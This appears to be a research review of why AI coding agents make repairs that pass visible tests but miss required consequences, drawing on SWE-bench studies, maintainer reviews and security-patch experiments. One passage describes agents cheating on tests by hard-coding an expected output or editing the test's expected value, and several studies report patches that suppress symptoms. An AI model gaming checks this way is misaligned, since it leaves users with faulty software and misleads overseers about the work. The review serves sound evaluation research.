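# Why AI agents repair the visible part of a problem and miss its consequences

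## What a complete repair has to cover

A coding agent is a language model that works on software, using tools to read and edit files, run commands and look at the output. One job people give these agents is repair, where someone reports that a program does something wrong and the agent changes the program to correct the fault.

A single fault can do harm in several places. A second copy of the code may contain the same mistake, a database may already hold wrong figures, and someone may have adapted another program to the error. An agent can fix the place named in the bug report, pass the test for it, and leave the rest unrepaired. Whether training encourages agents to do this is an open question.

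### Agents, patches and tests

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a published recipe for training coding agents, describes the agent's work as a loop. The agent starts with a written description of the problem and a codebase (all the files of a program). At each step it writes out some reasoning and issues a command to open or edit a file or run code, then uses the output to choose its next command. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or runs out of steps.

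The text description is usually an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted to the project. The agent answers with a patch, a proposed change to the code. A diff shows a patch with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added line. A test is a short program that runs part of the code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, turns these pieces into a grading scheme. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (changes that a developer asks a project to adopt) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept 2,294 merged pull requests that resolved an issue and included tests. The merged change serves as the reference patch and is typically small, averaging 32.8 lines across 1.7 files.

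The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but never sees the tests. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the graders apply the agent's patch and run two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch solves the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix, so they check for regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it. The patch counts as a success only if every test in both sets passes.

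In 2023 the best model Jimenez and colleagues tried resolved 1.96 percent of the tasks. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) ran 18 recent models on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers. The models resolved between 64.0 and 89.4 percent. Agents now pass this kind of check most of the time, so what the check covers matters a good deal.

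A repair can pass SWE-bench's tests while covering rather little. In the original benchmark, 60 percent of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. In one task that OpenAI chose as an example of a good sample, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the line that the developers added to the tests checks that same expression. A patch that handled only this expression would pass the new check. Pass-to-pass tests also cover less than their name suggests. Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 per task, but Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that the graders run only the test files that the developers' own change touched, so a regression in a distant part of the program can go unseen.

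Developers can also use such tests for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward scores only the final result. Song and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the submitted patch passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test, and 0 if it fails any. A working patch that the agent didn't submit before its budget ran out gets half credit.

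The model tries each problem four times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. If one attempt succeeds and three fail, the success scores 1 − 0 = 1 and each failure scores 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The update then makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely, whether careful or careless, and those of the failed attempts less likely. The score is the update's only information about the quality of the repair, so a part of the repair that no test checks has no direct effect on the score.

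### The invoice example

Suppose a firm sells billing software that adds tax to an amount and then cuts off everything after the second decimal place. Invoice 1042 is for $49.95 plus 8 percent tax, which comes to $53.946. The total should round to $53.95, but the program prints $53.94. A customer reports that the invoice is a cent short.

A developer writes one test, which checks that invoice 1042 comes to $53.95, and hands the report to an agent. The agent finds the function and changes one line:

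```diff
 def invoice_total(net, tax_rate):
-    return truncate_to_cents(net * (1 + tax_rate))
+    return round_to_cents(net * (1 + tax_rate))
```

The test passes. The change is correct and easy to review, and it deals with one of the five things that the fault requires.

| | What the fault affects | Before the patch | After the one-line patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The invoice total | $53.94, wrong | $53.95, right |
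| C2 | A refund routine with its own copy of the truncation | $53.94, wrong, though it matches the invoice | $53.94, a cent less than the buyer paid |
| C3 | A nightly export of new invoices to the accounts, which adds a cent to offset the error | $53.95, right | $53.96, wrong |
| C4 | Totals already in the database | Some are a cent low | Some are a cent low |
| C5 | Documentation of the rule | Gives truncation as the rule | Gives truncation as the rule |

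C3 is the worst of these. Years ago somebody noticed that the accounts came out low and, instead of looking for the cause, made the export add a cent whenever the truncation had cut off half a cent or more. The export is correct only because it compensates for the function's error, so fixing the function without changing the export makes correct accounts wrong. A pass-to-pass test on the export would catch this, but the example has none.

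C4 is different because editing the function doesn't change the figures that the program stored last year. The agent could write a script to correct them. If it isn't authorized to alter financial records, and quite possibly it shouldn't be, it can tell someone who is.

A *required consequence* is a change, or a warning to someone, that is needed to stop the reported fault from doing harm somewhere. The *visible check* is whatever the agent or its judge can see when the work is accepted. Here it is the test on invoice 1042, but in other cases it could be a diff, a demonstrated attack or a user's reaction. A *surface repair* satisfies the visible check but leaves at least one required consequence unhandled. A *complete repair* handles every required consequence and breaks nothing that worked.

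Research on automatic program repair used a narrower version of this definition before language models took over the work. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, divide a program's possible inputs into those it handles incorrectly and those it handles correctly. A perfect patch corrects the program's behavior on every input in the first group and breaks it on none in the second. They use the term incomplete fixing for a patch that corrects only some of the first group, and regression introduction for one that breaks inputs that used to work. The one-line patch does both, through C2 and C3. But their scheme covers only what a program does with its inputs. C4 concerns past outputs and C5 concerns what people read, so required consequences have to be defined more broadly.

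The scope of a complete repair also needs a limit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in which the developers had fixed three separate faults in one SymPy function in a single change. The issue text given to the agent mentions one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the fault in the text and failed the tests for the others. Under the definition used here, that is not a surface repair, because the other two faults do not follow from the reported one and nobody had told the agent about them. C2, by contrast, is the reported mistake in a second location, and searching the code for truncation would find it. Many real cases will fall between these two, so anyone who wants to score completeness has to decide who determines what a repair should cover.

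### Incompleteness, cheating and overreach

People often confuse surface repairs with two other failures: deliberately cheating on a test and changing more than the problem needs. The three need different remedies.

In a surface repair, the agent's change may be sound, and the problem is what it left out, not any trick. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of several software tasks, has a category for such patches among the failed ones it collected. Typical signs include a fix to one data format but not another, or to one code path but not an equivalent path elsewhere, which matches C2 almost exactly. A separate category covers patches that change the symptom but not its source. In the invoice example, that would mean adding a cent on the page that displays the invoice.

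This happens in real projects with fairly capable agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 tasks that have short reference patches and that no agent in the study solved. The best agents found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. In 10 of the 12, they failed because they patched the symptom or misjudged how far the fix should extend. In one task, from the plotting library matplotlib, a figure's resolution doubled when a user reloaded it on certain Mac computers. The agent changed the display code in four files, whereas the developers changed three lines in the code that saves the figure. The agents had only their own tests to go by, so the work looked finished to them when their fixes passed, but those fixes failed the hidden tests.

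Cheating means getting the test to pass without doing the repair. An agent could insert a line that returns $53.95 whenever the invoice number is 1042, or change the expected figure in the test to $53.94. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists general versions of both among the shortcuts available to coding agents during training. In a 2025 guide to prompting its models, Anthropic suggests telling them that "Tests are there to verify correctness, not to define the solution."

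A special case for invoice 1042 leaves C1 undone for every other invoice. A reviewer who reads the diff will probably notice it, and a hidden test on any other affected invoice will fail. Neither check is likely to catch the one-line patch above, because its diff looks right and it produces correct invoices. Only a test that issues a refund, or a reviewer who knows the refund routine exists, will reveal C2.

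A patch alone may not show whether an agent cheated or just repaired the problem incompletely. Yu and colleagues describe the worst case of incomplete fixing as a patch that repairs only the single input in the failing test, and the repair tools they studied could produce such a patch without any intent. *The Verification Horizon* also counts as evidence what the agent wrote in its reasoning, for instance about hidden tests or how the benchmark works.

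Agents can also change more than a repair requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) describes a bug that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 fixed it but also added 60 lines of input validation and other handling that no test required. Such excess is harder to measure in whole projects. Goel and colleagues split each successful patch into blocks, undid one block at a time and reran the tests, counting a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. By this standard, about 11 percent of the code blocks in an average agent patch on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks the researchers probed, 89 percent changed what the program does.

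That measure recognizes code as needed only if the tests check what it does. If a test on invoice 1042 were the only check, the method would mark the code edits for C2 and C3 as unneeded. Judged by the tests alone, 33 percent of the code blocks in the human developers' patches also count as unneeded. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper bound on real excess. Without an independent list of required consequences, the method cannot distinguish a thorough repair from one with unnecessary changes.

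The same patch can also have both faults, for example if it adds unnecessary validation to the invoice function while the refund routine still truncates. Simply telling an agent to change more would not help with that. Existing categories don't always separate the two failures either. Sonwane and colleagues put unrelated edits and altered tests under one heading, "change discipline". Most of the 100 failed patches they sampled fell under that heading, but the patches came largely from small, older models and a language model classified them, so we can infer little about current agents from the count.

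### Training or something else

Training may be one reason agents miss the consequences of a problem. If an agent is rewarded for passing the test on invoice 1042, and nothing it does about C2 to C5 changes that reward, it has no evident reason to learn to look for them. Human approval could have a similar effect when the reviewer sees only a tidy diff and a corrected invoice.

Surface repairs predate trained agents, though. Early repair tools such as GenProg recombined snippets of a program's existing code until the tests passed. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a study of three such tools in which 92 to 98 percent of the patches passed the tests without being a good general solution. According to Yu and colleagues, most of those patches avoided the bug by deleting functionality. These tools had not been trained with a reward, but they searched for any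 change that would pass the tests, so the tests influenced them during the repair itself. Surface repairs can therefore occur without training, but this result doesn't settle whether training makes them more frequent.

The failure may also have a more ordinary cause. The agent may not have searched far enough to find the refund routine, or may have found it but not understood it. Or it may have taken the request literally, since the customer complained about one invoice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises users who want more than the task strictly requires to ask for it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes a standard prompt that tells the agent to "cover the root cause or core ask, not just a symptom". If such an instruction is enough to produce the fuller repair, the agent already had the ability and its default behaviour was at fault. But training could have produced that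 narrow default, so a successful prompt would not rule out the training signal as a cause.

Do agents learn to repair only the visible part of a problem from signals that capture only what a test, a diff or a satisfied user can show, or would they do this even without those signals?

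## Patches that pass the tests and leave the problem partly unsolved

About a tenth to a quarter of the agent patches that pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified are wrong, depending on which agents researchers examine and how strictly they check. Some of these patches fix only the visible part of the problem, but others contain ordinary coding mistakes. In many borderline cases, the bug report doesn't make clear what the correct behavior is.

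### Comparing the agent's patch with the developers' patch

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 877 passing patches from three agent systems, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. They first ran each project's whole test suite, not just the test files that SWE-bench's graders run. Of the patches, 68 (7.8 percent) failed a test that the developers' own fix passes. One of them, for the web framework Django, added a function that encodes session data in an older format, but the existing function for decoding that format couldn't read the result.

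To find differences that no existing test covers, they built a tool called PatchDiff. It works in four steps:

1. It applies the agent's patch to one copy of the project and the reference patch to another, and skips pairs whose code is identical.
2. It runs the project's tests on both copies and records which functions call which. From these records it picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that either contain a change or lead to one.
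3. For each function, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches, the surrounding code and a sample chain of calls from each copy. The model compares the patches and writes a test meant to pass on one copy and fail on the other. It gets ten attempts, plus two rounds of corrections for tests that fail on both.
4. It runs each promising test 20 times on each copy, and keeps the test only if it passes every time on one copy and fails at least once on the other.

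PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6 percent. A patch that behaves differently from the developers' patch may still be correct, because theirs is only one way to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues therefore judged a sample of 77 of these patches by hand. They found 22 (28.6 percent) certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 (66.2 percent), because the issue didn't specify the behavior on which the two patches differed. In one such case, saving a figure in matplotlib caused a crash. The agent's patch stops the crash, but a reloaded figure has no canvas, the object that displays it. The developers' patch keeps the canvas available, though the issue didn't specify this.

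If the sample is typical, about 11 percent of all the passing patches were wrong, including those that only the full test suite caught. The true share is higher if some of the undecided patches were wrong too.

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke something that had worked before, and 6 fixed the reported problem for only some valid inputs. Another 3 made harmful changes unrelated to the problem, and 2 contained plain coding errors. One partial fix was for a clustering routine in the scikit-learn library that crashed when a certain setting was a fraction. The agent didn't find every piece of code that handled the setting, so some fractions still caused an error.

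An agent's patch for SymPy hid a symptom and broke something else. When automatic evaluation was switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points as if their coordinates were imaginary. The agent disabled the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. SymPy then accepted ordinary points, but also points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject. The developers' own fix corrected the check.

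Wang and colleagues traced each difference in the sample to its cause. An addition by the agent caused 21 of the differences, and an omission caused only 4. In most of the rest, both patches made the same change in different ways. This sample counts against the idea that agents mainly leave things out.

PatchDiff is poorly suited to detecting omissions, though, because it uses the developers' patch as the standard and tests only functions that existing tests already call. In the invoice example, it could expose the error in the refund routine only if the developers had repaired that routine and some test called it. If they had overlooked it too, both patches would issue the same wrong refund, and PatchDiff would not detect the error.

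### Stronger tests and newer models

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added tests to the benchmark. They used GPT-4o to work out where in a project new tests belonged and to write them, then ran the new tests on both the agents' patches and the reference patch. Where the results differed, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had been too weak.

In one example, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn was supposed to ignore missing data. In the original test, the x and y values are missing from the same rows. An agent's patch dropped the missing x values and the missing y values separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. This passes the original test, but the function fails if just one x value is missing.

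The researchers found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across two subsets of SWE-bench. On the 26 in SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests, or 15.7 percent. On the 23 in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, they rejected 170 of 599, or 28.4 percent. These rates apply only to tasks already known to have weak tests. The paper's total of 345 wrong patches marked as passing also includes some that were marked that way because the program that parses the test logs made errors.

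The count of 26 weak tasks out of 500 depends as much on the test generator as on the benchmark. The next year, some of the same researchers tried a more aggressive method. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for 50.2 percent of the same 500 tasks. The researchers first had a language model write tests for lines near the change that existing tests never ran. Then they had it write deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and a new test to catch each one. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 percent) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

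Some of those rejections are debatable. In the paper's main example, 25 patches pass a database password to another program without first converting it to text, which fails if the password was set as a number. The issue asks for a change in how Django passes the password on, and one could argue either way about whether the fix should handle numeric passwords. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes how *SWE-bench*-style tests can also reject correct work when they demand more than the issue states. But *SWE-ABS* looks for untested lines only within the function or class that the patch changed, so it would probably miss a faulty copy of the code in another file.

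These studies all used agents from 2025 or earlier. The best evidence on a newer model comes from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which checked patches by Claude Opus 4.8 against formal specifications. A formal specification states mathematically what the code must do for every permitted input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody chose. For a matplotlib bug that cut off part of a histogram, the specification requires the plot's bounds to enclose every point and touch the outermost point on each side. A patch is flawed if it violates the specification for even one permitted input.

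Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0 percent of the tasks by the ordinary tests, but about a quarter of its passing patches were flawed in this sense. A more structured description in plain language didn't solve this problem, but the correct formal specification raised the share of tasks resolved to 95.1 percent.

When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56 percent of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they covered only part of the required behavior. This looks more like a failure to work out what the repair required than a choice to skip work the model knew was needed. These results don't show whether training contributed to that failure.

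Each study used a stricter check than the one before, so the figures of 11, 20 and 25 percent don't show a worsening trend. The problem is also not new. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual audit of 251 patches written by a GPT-4 agent, which found that 12.75 percent were wrong but passed the tests. The newer results do show that higher test scores haven't eliminated the problem. *ChainSWE* (2026) documents a similar case with GPT-5.5, in which a half-finished repair caused a test to fail after the next bug had been fixed correctly.

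### What project maintainers would reject

All of these checks depend heavily on the developers' patch, so they reveal little about consequences the developers missed. Someone who knows the project well might notice more. In March 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by agents. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four worked on scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The pull requests covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

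The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR counted patches that failed the automated tests as rejected, after a small check suggested that good patches seldom failed them. In that check, maintainers would have accepted a failing patch on only 1 of 27 issues.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these. METR treated that figure as the practical maximum and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

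We can't treat that gap as a rate of incomplete repair, because maintainers reject patches for many reasons. METR asked them to choose a main one:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or the solution has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is wordy, say, or ignores the project's conventions.

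Only the objections about core functionality and damage to other code concern whether a patch is complete. METR's charts show that the mix of objections varies by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also drew more objections about core functionality. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to having only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. A good part of the gap is therefore about style, particularly for the later models.

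Some of the rejected patches, however, needed more than finishing touches. METR also asked how far each patch had progressed toward something the maintainer would merge. Counting every patch rated above 80 percent as a success produced very similar adjusted results.

METR doesn't claim that its study found a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the remaining problems. METR also notes that the reviewers couldn't run the usual automated checks, that the issues were old, that some reviewers may have recognized the human patches, and that the study covers only three projects and one agent set-up.

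The newest model METR tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, and METR says more recent models might give different results. The gap seemed to widen over time in its data, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the trend is not statistically significant when the analysis includes only the best model of each period.

### Nine bugs in Kubernetes

A smaller experiment shows in more detail what agents overlook. In May 2026, the blog of CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, published an engineer's test of agents on nine Kubernetes bugs. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has millions of lines of code. Contributors were already working on a fix for each bug, but the agents saw only the issue description.

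Every agent used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a limit of five minutes. They differed in how they could look at the code. One could only query a search index, which returned short extracts. Another had a full copy of the code and ordinary search commands, and a third had both. The engineer's scheme compared each patch with the contributors' fix and gave it 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

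| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Files | Whether the patch changed the right files |
| Location | Whether the fix was in the right function or layer |
| Mechanism | Whether it respected the system's design or only patched the symptom |
| Tests | Whether it updated existing tests or added useful ones |
| Completeness | Whether it carried the change through to all the code that needed it |

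One of the bugs, number 134540, appears when two operations race to set up the same storage mount. The slower one gets an error because the item already exists. The error is harmless here, since the mount is in place, but Kubernetes treated it as a failure.

In the contributors' fix, the function that encounters the error returns it in a form its caller can identify, and the caller checks for that specific error and continues. All three agents instead discarded the error where it arose. Their patches resolve the complaint, because Kubernetes no longer reports the failure, but the caller can no longer tell whether a mount was just created or already existed.

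Programmers would call this a change to the error contract, the agreement between a function and its callers about which failures it will report. The engineer judged the agents' version functionally similar but wrong in design, and gave no example of a caller it broke, so the harm is a risk rather than a demonstrated fault. The two agents with a full copy of the code also noticed that part of the fix was already there, and did not make the second change.

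Bug 138191 is closer to the refund routine in the invoice example. Kubernetes listed the successive runs of a container, a packaged program, by time, but a newer run can carry an earlier time if the machine's clock goes backward. The fix is to sort by attempt number instead. Two separate routines did the sorting, and the agent that had only the search index fixed just one of them.

The two failures probably have different causes. The post reports the missed sort only for the agent that saw only extracts of the code, which suggests that the agent hadn't seen enough of it. Limited access can't explain the discarded error, because agents that had all the code also discarded it.

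The time limit doesn't explain much either. Only one of the 27 runs used the full five minutes, although that run was on bug 134540. The agent that missed the second sort finished after 1 minute and 34 seconds. The engineer said that agents "stop once the immediate issue appears resolved."

On another bug, number 138000, all three agents fixed the central fault but missed the changes this required in a connected file. But they did well on two bugs whose descriptions named the file, the function and the expected behavior, which is consistent with the view that vague requests cause part of the problem. The experiment covered only nine bugs and one model, so it can illustrate these failures but can't show how common they are. The contributors' fixes were also still under review, so the standard for a correct answer could have changed later.

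### Bugs that need edits in several places

Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested each of four commercial agents on a larger set of 404 such bugs, 372 in Java projects and 32 in Python. The developer's fix for each bug had changed at least two separate blocks of code. For the Java bugs, the instructions told the agents how to run the failing tests, so they could check their patches against those tests as they worked.

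| Agent and model | Passed all tests | Edited every file the developers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 375 | 267 |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 353 | 304 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 174 | 199 |
| Qwen Code (Qwen3-coder-flash) | 109 | 163 |

Claude Code passed the tests on 93 percent of the bugs but edited all the relevant files on only 66 percent, so at least 108 of its passing patches must have missed at least one file that the developers changed. The weaker agents often edited the right files but failed to fix the bug.

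Some of those 108 patches are shorter solutions rather than surface repairs. For example, a text-encoding library could crash when a value was missing. The developers deleted one helper file, added a safe comparison to another, and used it in the code that crashed. Claude Code put the safety checks directly into that code. Both versions remove the fault, and Nashid and colleagues cite the case as a reason not to treat the developers' choice of files as the only correct one. Someone would have to inspect the 108 patches to tell which are surface repairs. The measure can also miss omissions, since most of the Java bugs involve only one file, and an agent that edits one of two faulty places in that file gets full credit.

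In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a repair system called Agentless passed the tests on 13 tasks where the human fix had changed several files. In 12 of them, Agentless edited only one file. The researchers comment that such small edits may be valid but may also be less general or harder to maintain.

### What gets missed

Liu and colleagues also examined 150 tasks that at least one of three repair systems had failed. All three systems ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call a patch that fixes only part of a problem an "incomplete repair", and they classify these patches by what the agent overlooked. Some agents missed an explicit link in the code, for example by changing one implementation of a shared interface and not the others. Others missed a purely logical link, such as a pattern that occurs in several places and needs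 to stay consistent. Liu and colleagues trace incomplete repairs to missing knowledge of the codebase, which supports limited search as an explanation. However, unlike the other patches in this section, most of these had failed the tests, so they don't show which flaws the tests let through.

The table below groups the missed consequences by type. The best-measured failure is in the edited code itself. The new tests in *UTBoost* and *SWE-ABS* and the specifications of Ma and colleagues mostly expose further inputs that this code handles wrongly. Evidence about the rest of the program is more limited and comes largely from individual cases. The least evidence concerns data, as none of these studies checked whether an agent corrected, or even mentioned, records that a fault had already spoiled.

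| What the repair misses | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other inputs to the same code | A missing x value in seaborn | Large samples in *SWE-ABS* and Ma and colleagues; smaller ones in *UTBoost* and Wang and colleagues |
| Duplicate code | The second sorting routine in Kubernetes | One bug in the CNCF experiment; a category in Liu and colleagues |
| Callers and connected code | The connected file in Kubernetes bug 138000 | The CNCF experiment; regressions in Wang and colleagues; the "breaks other code" rejections in METR's study; possible cases in Nashid and colleagues |
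| Error contracts | The discarded mount error | One bug in the CNCF experiment; Liu and colleagues describe a Django patch that ignores every error from a failing step |
| Data | Session data that the existing decoder can't read | One case in Wang and colleagues, about new data and not old records |
| Tests | Old tests left unchanged after the behavior changes | An observation in the CNCF experiment; METR told its reviewers to ignore missing tests |

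## Incomplete security fixes by agents and by people

A report of a security flaw often comes with a proof of concept, a small program or input that demonstrates the attack. After the repair, an engineer or an agent can run it again, and if the attack no longer works, the repair looks finished. But a proof of concept tests only one route to the flaw, and other inputs or parts of the program may also reach it. Attackers look for these other routes, including ones that ordinary users may never encounter.

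### Patches that stop only the demonstrated attack

In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran three automated repair systems on 209 security flaws from 20 open-source projects. Of the patches that stopped the proof of concept and passed the project's existing tests, more than 40 percent failed the tests that the developers had added with their own fix.

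In one example, a function in the programming language PHP lists the values between two endpoints. Given certain mixtures of numbers and text, it treated a number as text and crashed. The repair system added a check just before the crash that rejects such mixtures with an error message. The developers instead corrected the faulty condition that had sent those inputs to the wrong part of the function. Both patches stop the crash, but the repair system's version fails the developers' new test. The function should return ten numbers when listing the values from 9.9 down to 0, and that version returns an error.

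Some of the 40 percent may be defensible alternatives, because the new tests reflect how the developers chose to solve the problem. Even so, some patches clearly pass the first round by suppressing a crash without restoring the program's intended behavior. To catch such patches, Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), a benchmark of flaws in C and C++ programs, also runs the patched program on many generated inputs (fuzzing) and compares its behavior with that of the developers' fixed version.

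When the only check is an ordinary test suite, a patch can pass without stopping the attack at all. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, had a Gemini Flash model write 319 patches for 64 flaws in Java programs. Of these, 33 (10.3 percent) passed the ordinary tests but left the program open to the demonstrated attack. Another 51.4 percent failed both the ordinary tests and the security test, usually because the model had chosen the wrong way to fix the flaw. The model received a single prompt and couldn't run anything, so these results are weak evidence about agents, but they show that misunderstanding can be more common than partial repair.

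### The FLAWED study

1Password, which sells password managers and other security products, tested two models on flaws that were hard to repair completely. It published the study, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, in August 2026 and updated it in October. The study's name, FLAWED, stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

The company's research unit picked six flaws in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Chrome and the Spring AI library. Fixing each flaw required changes in several files, functions or code paths. All six had become public so recently that the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes in training. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5 each wrote 540 patches per flaw, 20 for each combination of nine prompts and three set-ups. Some prompts included correct or incorrect information about the cause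 and the fix. The researchers discarded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked up the real fix.

Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0 percent fixed the flaw without changing anything else that mattered. Another 20.1 percent fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones. The other 53.9 percent failed to fix the flaw, added a new one, or both. The researchers had expected more than 67 percent of the patches to be clean fixes.

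Most of the failed patches left at least one attack route open. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 49.3 percent of all the patches had this flaw. The models often concentrated on the route in the proof of concept and overlooked similar code elsewhere, which the researchers call "tunnel vision". The second sorting routine in the Kubernetes experiment was missed in the same way, but the omission was harmless.

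More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile, 1Password's term for patches that block the way to a dangerous operation but leave the operation in place. In Spring AI, text from users could reach an evaluator, a component that carries out text as instructions. A sound repair replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that can do much less. Both models often neutralized certain characters in the user's text instead. That may stop the demonstrated attack, but text in some other form might still reach the unrestricted evaluator.

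A fragile patch is a surface repair only if another route to the operation exists, and 1Password calls the operation only "potentially reachable". 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page reports that 17 percent of all patches fix the flaw robustly.

### What better information changed

The models' lack of knowledge about each flaw probably doesn't fully explain their failures. Even when 1Password gave them only information it had carefully vetted, the share of clean fixes rose to just 31 percent. With wrong information about the cause or the fix, that share fell to 15 percent.

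Those two percentages may not measure the same thing. Underhill reports success rates of 15.2 percent with wrong guidance, 50.4 percent with no guidance and 65.0 percent with correct guidance. These figures seem to count every patch that closed the flaw, including those that changed other behavior.

On that broader measure, correct guidance added about 15 points and wrong guidance took away 35. The models often followed bad advice even when the results of running the code contradicted it, so some of the failures came from relying too heavily on the request. But about a third of the patches written with correct guidance also failed. If the 65 and 31 percent figures describe the same prompts, about half of the patches that closed the flaw disturbed something else.

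Knowing the cause of a flaw is therefore not enough to fix it. An agent can know the cause and the right kind of fix but still miss some of the places that need it, or lack the skill to make the change. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether training is responsible, because 1Password didn't compare models trained in different ways.

### How reliable the FLAWED figures are

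1Password deliberately chose flaws with complicated fixes, so the 26 percent is not a success rate for security repairs in general. *Model-generated patches*, noze's commentary on the study, points out that 1Password sells security and says readers should consider this when weighing its conclusion that people must still review these patches. The commentary adds that others can check the result, because the study names its six flaws and defines its outcome categories. 1Password has also released the patches and its tools.

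Other critics objected to the constraints on the models, which worked with default tool settings and cost limits and were deliberately misled by some prompts. 1Password now acknowledges feedback that these choices may have limited what the agents could produce, and says a useful next question is whether stronger verification would change the results. Anthropic advised the researchers to verify patches by running them, not just reading them, and to keep experts as the final reviewers.

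The grading is a more serious weakness. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) is a hostile blog post, but it cites specific sections of the research paper for its points about method. The two models under test also graded the patches, both their own and each other's, and their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9 percent of the time.

In the Linux case, the graders used the maintainers' first fix as the correct answer, although it contained an error that the maintainers corrected in their next change. The same error appeared in 248 of the models' 783 Linux patches, and the graders caught it in 24. Even if the graders had marked the other 224 as clean, correcting those marks would lower the 26.0 percent figure by less than four points. In the Chrome case, around 40 percent of the patches with the right overall design moved the flaw into another piece of code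 instead of removing it, and the graders marked many of these as clean.

Both of these documented errors make the models look better than they were. Random grading errors would also make the differences between prompts look smaller, so good guidance may have helped more than the figures suggest. The exact percentages are doubtful, but there is better evidence that the models tend to patch the demonstrated route and miss a parallel one. Even flyingpenguin accepts this finding, because the researchers reached it by reading the patches.

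Security tests can also be too strict. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) describes *CVE-Bench*, an independent benchmark of 20 real flaws, most with compact fixes. Many of the developers' fixes came with no tests, so a language model wrote them. According to a correction in the write-up, five of the tests had rejected valid fixes that differed from the developers' own. Correcting those tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points.

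### Several routes to protect

*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a program and a description of what it should do, and set them the harder task of finding the flaws as well as repairing them. AI agents had built the 353 programs and planted at least three flaws in each, with at least two routes to every flaw. Hidden tests covered at least ten kinds of attack per program. A patch passed only if it stopped all the attacks and kept the program working.

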